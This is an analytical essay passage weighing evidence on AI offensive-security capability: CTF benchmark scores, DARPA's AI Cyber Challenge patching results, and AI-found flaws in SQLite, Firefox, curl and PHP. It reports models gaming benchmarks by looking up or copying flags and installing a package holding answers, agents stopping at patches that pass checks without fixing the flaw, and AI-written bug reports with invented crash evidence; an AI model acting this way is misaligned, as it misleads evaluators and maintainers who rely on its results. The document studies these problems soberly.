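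*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level contests. Each task has a description, some starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer. In one task, the target is a website that requires a password and several one-time codes. The model gets a copy of the site's code with a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a separate server. The code contains a password that someone left in one file and a faulty comparison in another that lets a visitor skip the codes. A model that uses both against the server gets the real flag and submits it, and the evaluator compares it with the answer key.

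*The Agent Web Model* (2020), which describes web hacking in a form suited to reinforcement learning, calls the flag an "unambiguous victory condition". Checking a flag has four of Jason Wei's five properties almost perfectly, since comparing two strings is quick, easy to repeat and very hard to pass by luck. The fifth, partial credit, is missing, so Zhang and colleagues also split the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. For each task they wrote a program that solves it, so a defender of verifier's law can't excuse a failure on Cybench by saying that the task was impossible.

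*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) suggested that a flag can also serve as a training signal. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project, CTF-Dojo, which trained agents on 486 attempts that had found the right flag. Success rates rose by up to 11.6 percentage points, although nobody had checked how those attempts reached their flags.

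### Scores on three test sets

InterCode-CTF, the easiest of the three sets, came from *InterCode* (2023) and has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in 2023. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that its agents had solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with five attempts per task and 30 turns per attempt. The paper left out 15 tasks, most of which needed web resources that had gone offline.

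Little of that rise came from training. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks when given one attempt of ten turns, and 79 when given better prompts and tools, more turns and five attempts. InterCode-CTF scores therefore reflect how researchers used a model more than how fast models learn.

NYU CTF Bench has 200 university-level tasks from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Shao and colleagues gave five models five attempts at each task, and no model solved more than 12.5% of any category. Two later agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, scored 13.5% and 19.0%, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026).

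Cybench covers a much wider range of difficulty. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on its easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes on its hardest. In August 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks with one attempt and 15 steps per task. Three attempts and web search raised its score only to 20%. Without hints, no model solved a task that took the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Researchers have since used human times like these to estimate models' time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete.

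Most models scored below 25% on Cybench through late 2024. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score then reached 82% by November 2025, after rising sharply in the second half of that year. Jason Wei published his forecast in July 2025, just before this rise, so Cybench is a fairer test of it than InterCode-CTF, where scores had peaked seven months earlier.

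Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a score of 100%. A summary of its cybersecurity chapter, *Section 3*, says that Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints. If the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full set. On the same 35 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 89%, Sonnet 4.6 96% and Opus 4.6 100%.

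These are success rates for single attempts, not the best of several tries. The summary's page on *Cybench* gives 10 trials per task for Mythos Preview and 30 for the others. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) describes the Opus 4.6 score as success within 30 tries, which would be much less impressive, but this doesn't match the summary.

Other testers used different rules. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, allowed three attempts, 300 steps and $40 per task, while *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used 39 tasks and averaged three runs. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran only the 23 tasks of medium difficulty but gave the models web access. Princeton University's *Cybench Leaderboard* reports a single run per model. The resulting scores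 don't form one curve:

| Test of Cybench tasks | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 40 tasks, one attempt, 15 steps | Best model 17.5% |
| *Cybench Leaderboard*, with a January 2025 model | 40 tasks, one run costing $5.88 | Best model 25% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 35 tasks, average of 10 single attempts | Mythos Preview 100% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, July 2026 | 23 tasks, one attempt, 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, web access | Average of 22 models 41.5% |
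| Milner and colleagues, August 2026 | $3 per attempt | Median of six models 36% |

Opus 4.6 scored 100% in Anthropic's test and passed 20 of 23 tasks in the test with the 30-minute limit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that models consistently failed Cybench tasks that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Better models explain part of the gap between that finding and a score of 100% two months later, but different test rules may also explain part of it. The rise within Anthropic's own series of scores is better evidence of progress because the tasks stayed the same.

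### RAND's two studies

RAND, a US research organisation, gave the same CTF challenges to people and then to an AI agent (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, it randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once.

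In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands by itself, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the first study had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in mostly when a process hung. They conclude that, as of April 2026, anyone who can install Claude Code could use it to solve these challenges.

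The second study didn't test novices, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. One model also saved time by building on progress that another had left behind on a target. And RAND changed both the models and the way of using them at the same time. The flags were just as easy to check in 2025, so ease of checking alone can't explain why people with chatbots failed where the agent succeeded.

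### Leaked answers and staged targets

Models can look up published solutions, as some did in CAISI's tests, or remember them from training. Memorization was a minor problem for most of the first Cybench scores, because nearly all the successes were on tasks published after the models' training data ended. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran later. By April 2026, though, the tasks had been public for at least two years.

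Older test sets show clearer signs of leakage. On NYU's contest tasks, Claude 3 beat the median human team in the 2022 final but scored nothing in the 2023 final, which Zhang and colleagues note took place after its training data ended. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested older models on NYU tasks and on new tasks from five live contests. The models solved 14.4% of the NYU tasks and 6.3% of the new ones. The new tasks may have been harder, but when Lee and colleagues told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about the NYU tasks, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%.

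Looking up answers had a larger effect. Web search raised one agent's NYU score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the agent's logs contained 63 cases where it copied a flag. In one case, it installed a software package that contained the answers to the whole test set.

Kouremetis and colleagues found shortcuts in 37.1% of successful Cybench attempts when models had web access and no instruction against cheating. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records they examined, but they used narrower definitions, and other testers may have told their models not to cheat. With an instruction to solve the tasks honestly, successes without cheating rose from 132 to 174 overall, even though one model's run had to be left out, and from 8 to 20 for Opus 4.8. So models often looked up answers to tasks they could solve without help, and removing every cheated success from a score would understate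 the models' ability.

Direct recall of flags seems rare. Milner and colleagues traced 1,056 flags and found that models had recalled nine from memory. Depending on the test set, 62% to 87% of the flags came after a demonstrated exploit. In other cases the model read the flag without attacking anything, or worked it out without testing its reasoning on the target. These cases support prediction 3, because the check accepted successes that didn't show the intended skill. An audit like this can't easily detect a model that remembers the method of a published solution and then carries it out.

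The best way to address the concern about leaked answers is to test models on new tasks. Irregular keeps its tasks private, and the best models' average score on the hard ones rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Cybench scores rose over the same period, so leaked answers can't account for all of that rise. Irregular also changed the tools around the models during this period and attributes part of the gain to those changes.

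Even an honest success may be weak evidence of the ability to carry out real attacks. A CTF player knows that the target has a flaw and usually where to start looking. Irregular found that even models that wrote correct commands lost track of larger, messier environments and struggled to change plans when blocked. *Section 3* reports that Mythos Preview, despite its perfect Cybench score, failed to find new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

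Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen tasks are still proxies for real skills, and some of their tasks use flaws from real products. This supports using the tasks to test whether an AI can exploit a flaw, but not whether it can choose a target or avoid notice. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who actively defend the target.

### The same check, different results

Every CTF task ends with the same comparison of two strings. If checkability alone determined how fast AI learns, all kinds of CTF task should have fallen at about the same time. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, found large differences instead:

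| Category | Reliably automated by mid-2026 | Still needing people |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Known attacks on common ciphers | Advanced lattice problems, tasks that require new mathematics |
| Web | Common flaws, such as commands slipped into a database query | Flaws in one application's own rules, flaws that depend on exact timing |
| Binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs) | Most standard memory flaws, browser exploits | The hardest operating-system tasks, obscure targets |

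Difficulty explains some of this, which prediction 1 allows for. In the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a leading contest, models solved all but one of the binary exploitation tasks, and the one they didn't solve was the hardest. Browser exploits fit the law less well. They are among the hardest things human players attempt, yet models are unexpectedly good at them. Macaulay and colleagues think this is because researchers have published so much about browser security, which gives models plenty to learn from. They also report that the kinds of task AI struggles with become easier for it once someone publishes a solution.

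At another 2026 contest, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 tasks. One of the other three involved about eight gigabytes of data, which the organisers had to hand out physically. Another was a video game on a real console, and the third required tricking the organisers in person. Checking a flag from any of the three takes an instant. A defender of the law could fairly reply with Karpathy's point about resets, since an AI can't practise persuading an organiser thousands of times. But that reply doesn't work for browser exploits or for many of the tasks that models still fail, because these run entirely in software.

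There is less evidence for these explanations than for the differences. Macaulay and colleagues relied on contests they watched or played in, published tests and three interviews. They describe cryptography as the first category that AI could solve, but other results don't fit this account. On InterCode-CTF in 2023, GPT-4 solved 21% of the cryptography tasks and 60% of the general skills tasks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that builds security AI, compared their agent with human experts on 54 tasks. The agent took 9 minutes on the reverse engineering tasks, while the humans took almost five days, but it took about twice as long as the humans on cryptography.

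The ranking of categories depends on the test and the year, but progress was uneven across categories in all of these comparisons, which suggests that checkability alone didn't set the pace. The comparisons can't show how much checkability helped with CTF tasks as a whole, because every category has a flag.

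## 2024 to 2025: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) set tasks with different kinds of checks, whereas CTF tasks all share one kind. Its contestants built automated systems that found flaws, repaired them and judged reports of possible flaws, all in the same programs.

The contest began in 2023, seven years after the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, whose systems used no language models. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. The fullest account comes from Cen Zhang of Georgia Tech (not the Zhang who led Cybench) and colleagues. Many of them had competed in the contest, some for the winner, Team Atlanta, but the organisers supplied the records and helped with the study.

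Each finalist's system had to run for about 143 hours without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. A team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The systems worked on 48 scored challenges, which the organisers built from 24 open-source projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that the answers would not be in any language model's training data. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the system also received a list of recent code changes and looked only for flaws that those changes had introduced or exposed.

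### The tasks and their checks

A system could score in four ways under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025):

| Task | Maximum points | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a flaw | 2 | The input reliably crashes the program through a supplied test entry point |
| Patch a flaw | 6 | The program builds, passes its tests and survives every known crashing input for that flaw |
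| Judge a bug report | 1 | The organisers' answer key |
| Bundle findings | 7 | Tests of whether the linked items concern the same flaw |

The bug reports described possible flaws the way static analysis tools do. These tools look for suspicious code without running it and often raise false alarms. A bundle linked a proof, a patch and a report that a system had classified as being about the same flaw.

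The check on proofs is the strongest of the four. For the contest, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input cause a crash through one of the entry points, so a proof that passes is correct by definition. Some of the planted flaws, such as those that let an attacker run system commands, don't normally crash a program, but sanitizers report them as crashes.

The check on patches is weaker because no finite set of tests can confirm that a patch removes the flaw for every possible input and leaves everything else working. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls this "partial verifiability", meaning that a program can check whether a patch is plausible but not whether it is fully correct. The check is also slow, taking Team Atlanta more than ten minutes for one patch to the web server nginx.

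DARPA made the patch check stricter between the two rounds. In the semifinal, a system had to prove that a flaw existed before patching it, and the organisers tested the patch against that one proof. In the final, a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for the flaw. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by Trail of Bits, the team that came second, explains that the stricter check rewards fixing the cause of a flaw over blocking one particular input.

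The rules also banned some ways of passing without a real repair. If a program crashes because it frees the same block of memory twice, a patch can stop the crash by deleting every instruction that frees memory, but the program will then leak memory. The organisers reviewed patches by hand after the round to catch such cases. During the round, a patch that built but failed the tests carried no penalty, since real developers also revise their patches after failed tests. A system could therefore generate patches and use the tests to check them.

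Points for proofs, patches and judgments fell steadily over a challenge, from full value at the start to half at the deadline. DARPA then multiplied a team's total for the challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a system proves that a flaw exists a quarter of the way through a challenge and patches it at the halfway point. The proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Correctly bundling the two adds half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375. A good deal of guessing would lower this score only slightly. If half of the system's submissions on that challenge were wrong, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the total drops to about 8.8. With only one in ten right, the system would lose about two thirds of its points. An incorrect bundle was riskier because its value was subtracted from the team's score.

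### Semifinal and final results

In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, as DARPA (2025) reported. The percentages for both rounds come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

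Patching improved about as much as finding flaws, even though patches were checked less reliably. Taken alone, this counts slightly against prediction 1, that AI improves faster at well-checked tasks. But the comparison is too loose to settle the matter, because the two rounds used different flaws, budgets and rules, and the second round's models were a year newer. A patch was also worth three times as much as a proof, which gave teams a strong reason to work on patching.

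Published figures for the final differ because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and the organisers later corrected the total to 63. The numbers found and patched did not change. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses the original total, so it reports that 77% of the flaws were found and 61% patched. DARPA's corrected announcement wrongly describes the 68% patch rate as a share of the flaws identified, when it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

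The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. One project's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. The difference probably comes from further analysis after the event, since DARPA published its count while still reporting the flaws to maintainers.

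Results on the bug reports were less impressive. Eight of the 13 reports were genuine, so a system that called every report genuine would have got eight right. The best system that judged all 13 got ten right and another got nine, but 13 reports are too few to show much skill.

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits avoided guessing by calling a report genuine only if it matched a crash they had found. They could therefore confirm reports but never reject them. Team Atlanta still wrongly matched crashes to two of the five false reports.

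Bundles went better, with 91 of 99 correct. Most linked a proof to a patch that the system had made from that proof, so the link was easy to get right. Of the eight failures, seven contained an unsuccessful patch and one was a true mismatch.

### What language models added to fuzzing

Some of the planted flaws could be found without a language model. To find out how many, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on every entry point that led to a planted flaw. Each got 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They repeated the test three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. The test took 8,906 hours of processor time in total.

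| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the contest systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found 75% of the flaws in C but only 17% of those in Java. The Java programs' inputs were more structured, and their sample files were poorer. Many of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which slows a fuzzer down. The organisers also widened the gap by deliberately making many of the C flaws easy to find, because they meant those flaws to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart.

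The 22 extra finds are the clearest sign of what the contest systems could do beyond fuzzing. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of these finds, for two main reasons. Three teams added little except language models to basic fuzzing, and all three found flaws that the fuzzers missed. Two teams also had fuzzers that steer towards chosen code, but these led to no unique finds among the flaws in recent changes.

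One of the 22 was in curl. Its entry point expects a series of records, each with a type, a length and content. A random change usually makes a length wrong, so the program rejects the input. The code also reached the flaw through an indirect call, where the program selects which function to run only while it is running. A language model can read the source code, work out the format and write a valid input that reaches the flaw.

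Another bug was in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, in code that runs after compressed data is unpacked. Randomly changing a byte of compressed data usually produces something that won't unpack. The teams usually had their models write a short Python script to produce the input, and a script can prepare the required content and then compress it.

These finds came from better inputs, since the fuzzers had the same crash check. But the comparison doesn't isolate the language models' contribution, because the contest systems had larger budgets and some had private collections of sample files. Nobody has rerun the systems without the models. Team Atlanta insists that conventional program analysis remains essential, and put a lot of work into extending it.

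The models also had hints about where to look. Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in challenges that came with a list of recent code changes, although these challenges held fewer than half of all the planted flaws. Someone searching an old program for flaws wouldn't have such a hint, though a developer checking a new change would.

The seven flaws that neither method found include two in curl that required several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, where the models' errors added up. Zhang and colleagues trace the Java misses to one entry point in PDFBox with six flaws that cause hangs or exhaust memory. Different hangs are hard to distinguish with a crash check, so the systems' duplicate filters merged separate flaws. Once a fuzzer had found an easy hang, it also kept triggering that hang and couldn't reach the code beyond it.

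Even the contest's best check therefore gave clear results for most memory errors but ambiguous ones for hangs. Hangs were also harder to patch, because a memory crash comes with a report of where it happened, while a hang leaves little evidence of its cause. Four of the Java flaws that nobody patched were infinite loops. This fits the idea that better checks bring better results, although the cause of an infinite loop may also be inherently harder to find.

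### Patches that pass and are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave all 63 flaws to two simpler patching agents, MultiRetrieval and Claude Code. MultiRetrieval, which comes from Team Atlanta's system, searches the code and writes a patch. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received the crashing input and the sanitizer's report. They could try up to three patches in each of three runs. A program then checked that the patched code built, passed its tests and no longer crashed, and two experts read the patches that passed these checks.

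| Agent | Patches that passed every automatic check | Right on human review | Wrong on human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

MultiRetrieval produced more patches that passed the automatic checks than Claude Code did, but fewer that were correct. The margins are small, but a developer who used the automatic score to train or choose an agent would have favoured MultiRetrieval, which had more incorrect patches that passed.

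Reviewing the patches took far more effort than making them. Model use cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, while human review took one person a week for each agent. A program that could check the patches would have made this review unnecessary.

Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. When a program was stuck in an infinite loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions, which could also make the program stop halfway through a legitimate file. Other patches fixed only the code that crashed. In one case the mistake was in a shared memory-management function, and the agents changed one piece of code that called it, leaving the others exposed.

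Some patches removed the flaw but changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that the conversion depends on. Another patch made a program that unpacks archives rewrite links that point outside the target folder, when it should have rejected them. The tests covered neither behaviour. A few patches added new bugs, such as a memory leak, and some failed because the agents didn't know the subject well enough. In Wireshark, for example, they trusted the length recorded in a network packet, which an attacker can set to anything.

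These results support prediction 3, that AI produces output that passes a partial check without being right. They also show how a check can cause this during use, since an agent that retries after each failure will stop at the first patch that passes, right or not. But the same errors would appear if the agents didn't understand the programs, as with the packet lengths in Wireshark, so they don't show that training on partial checks taught the agents to take shortcuts. The contrast with proofs of vulnerability is also partly a matter of definition, because the contest counted any reliable crash in the project's own code as right.

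The contest systems did better than the two simple agents, but they also submitted wrong patches. Among counted patches, 84% of Team Atlanta's and 79% of Trail of Bits' were accurate. Shellphish, a university team, scored 100%, but on only 11 patches. It had fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to see whether it still crashed. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems used extra checks such as fuzzing, testing against several crashing inputs, or having a model review the patch. These checks filter out more wrong patches without any training, so they are not evidence for prediction 4.

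The third-placed team, Theori, also tried patching flaws that it couldn't prove. It produced three correct patches this way, according to Team Atlanta, which chose not to take the risk. So a model can sometimes repair a flaw without a crash to check against. Only 32% of Theori's counted patches were accurate, but much of the inaccuracy came from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how reliable patches without proofs are.

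With the best newer models, a larger share of passing patches are correct. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026 on the same 63 flaws. The best combinations correctly patched about 45, up from 33 for Claude Code with the older model, even though each combination had only one run. About 80% of their passing patches were correct, compared with 62% before. The weakest combination patched about 36, and around 60% of its passing patches were correct.

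This improvement fits poorly with a strict reading of verifier's law, because the automatic checks on these patches hadn't changed, yet the newer models got better at the part of patching that the checks don't test. They may have learned this from other training, including training on code with better checks.

Team Atlanta sorted 145 wrong patches by fault, and some had more than one. The most common fault, found in 55 patches, was changing or breaking normal behavior. Other faults included treating the symptom rather than the cause (38 patches) and adding a safeguard that was too weak (28). The reviewers disagreed about only four patches, so human judgment seems fairly consistent here, though slow.

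Team Atlanta then had a model choose among several agents' patches that had all passed the automatic checks. The patches it chose were almost always at least as good as the best single agent's. Comparing patches without running them therefore gave some evidence of correctness, perhaps because a clean repair stands out beside a clumsy one. Choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among more.

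*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs on 19 of the contest's Java flaws. It relied only on automatic checks, counting a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests. Claude Code succeeded on 16 flaws and the best specialised system on 13. If Claude Code's passing patches were wrong as often as those in the test by Zhang and colleagues, about six of the 16 would fail a human review.

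### System failures and supplied entry points

The final ranking is a poor measure of how well each system could find and repair flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to which systems kept running. Building all the test programs for one Wireshark challenge took about a terabyte of disk space. This probably brought down the Trail of Bits and Theori systems, which scored little or nothing in the later phases.

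Other teams lost points to ordinary bugs. Lacrosse, which came last, ran out of memory on its main machine and produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its points for patches because of an error in its submission code. Hours before the deadline, the winner, Team Atlanta, found that one line of its code would have skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path. In a final test, the organisers' folder names all contained that word.

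Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably ran just the fuzzers and simple patching agents could have finished in the top three. Spending on language models followed the ranking closely, but a system that has crashed also stops spending, so this doesn't show that more computing led to more points. Accuracy also mattered, since Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits until it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions.

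The combined results count a flaw as found if any team found it, so they depend less on any one system's failures. They are still a lower limit on what the systems could do. For instance, one flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs. Several teams had the sanitizer needed for another flaw, but only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

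The supplied entry points, however, were ready-made fuzzing harnesses, and a flaw earned points only if an input could reach it through one of them. DARPA did not score five projects that lacked harnesses. The 86% success rate therefore applies to code already prepared for automatic checking. It doesn't measure success on flaws that no harness reaches, or show whether an attacker could turn a crash into control of the program.

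The contest also measured very little learning. Nearly all the teams used commercial models without further training. Two teams trained open models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final, to find relevant code for its patching agents. The checks helped the systems choose among attempts during those 143 hours, but weren't used to train the models that made the attempts.

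## 2024 to 2026: bugs found in real software

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had a list of the flaws they planted. No such list exists for the browsers and web servers that people use every day, so when an AI reports a flaw in one of them, someone has to check whether the report is right. A crash or a working attack can settle this. Otherwise, it depends on the judgment of someone who maintains the software, or on whether a company thinks the report is worth paying for.

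### The first finds

In October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), which built the agent with Google DeepMind, believes this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. As a starting point, the researchers gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems the change might not have fixed.

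SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses −1 to refer to a row's own identifier. One function didn't handle −1, so it could write to memory just before the start of a list. The agent wrote a one-line query, ran it in a debugger and saw the program stop at an assertion, a line of code that halts a test version when a condition is false. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

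The crash also helped the agent understand the bug. Its earlier explanations had been vague, and the flaw it hit was slightly different from the one it was looking for. After the crash, the agent explained the cause accurately. The researchers then ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. They still thought a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably find at least as many flaws as Big Sleep could at the time.

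In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, who were about to use it. The flaw was a memory error with a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), and SQLite fixed it in version 3.50.2. Google already had clues from watching the attackers, so this case is weaker evidence that the agent could find such a flaw alone.

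The security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model code from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*). He used no agent, and the model had no tools, so it couldn't run the code or see a crash. It pointed to a place where one connection can free memory that another is still using. Willison's post of the same title quotes Heelan as saying he knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding a flaw of this kind. The kernel's developers accepted the find, and the record kept by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, links to three of their fixes.

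Companies confirmed flaws found by the security company XBOW's automated system by paying for its reports. The system sent them through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, for the reports of flaws they accept. In June 2025 it reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. Companies have good reason to reject bad reports because they have to pay for the ones they accept. But an automated system can send far more reports than any person, so it can rank highly even if companies accept only a modest share of them.

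### Mythos Preview, Firefox and PHP

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the CVEs, or entries in the standard public list of vulnerabilities, at 21 organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

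The search was also much better funded, since Anthropic had offered the companies up to $100 million in free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples, although recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain.

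Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and was one of the companies with access, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox that spring. The maintainer's judgment served as a strong check here because Mozilla had to change its own code for each fix.

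Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a download tool that Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that a scan of 178,000 lines of code produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug.

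The two flaws in PHP that became public in October 2026 had much stronger confirmation. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Constantin reports in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz found both flaws independently a few weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both are memory errors that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in, and each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

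PHP's developers released fixes on October 21 and credited researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI. Details had leaked before the planned announcement, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes came out.

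People disagree about how much of this the AI did. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, quotes a BBC correspondent who says researchers had suspected a flaw in 2024 but couldn't work out how to attack it until AI supplied a method. If so, AI contributed more to the exploit than to the discovery. Calif says it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

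The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 17 security issues found by human auditors, three of them high-severity. AI-assisted researchers later found two worse flaws. The comparison is rough because the auditors' budget covered only the most critical parts of the code, so it is weak evidence of how people and models would compare on equal budgets.

| Main confirmation | Finds | What it leaves open |
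|---|---|---|
| Crash | SQLite, 2024 | Whether an attacker could use the flaw |
| Attackers' own plans | SQLite, 2025 | Whether the AI could have found it without clues |
| Maintainers' judgment | Linux kernel, 2025; Firefox and curl, 2026 | Whether other maintainers would agree |
| Payment | XBOW's reports, 2025 | How many reports failed |
| Working attack and a second, independent find | PHP, 2026 | How much of the work people did |

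### Reports with invented evidence

For about a year, curl's maintainers received large numbers of AI-written reports that nobody had checked. The project had paid rewards for vulnerabilities since April 2019. By late 2024 it had confirmed 73 of 477 reports, or 15%, and paid an average of $1,220 per CVE, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. In the first half of 2025, only about 5% of reports proved genuine. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) calls about 20% of them AI slop, and he suspected AI in many of the others.

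In his slides, Stenberg dissects a fake report of a bug in a function that doesn't exist. It included an invented debugging session, crash and set of processor register contents. A language model had written that the crash was confirmed, but the sender had never run the program. Checking for a crash is easy and reliable, but someone has to do it, and these senders left that to the maintainers.

The project tried several defences, according to LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg. A form asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned senders could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. These measures targeted the senders without testing their evidence. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

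Even in this period, people who used AI carefully got good results. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as saying he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes.

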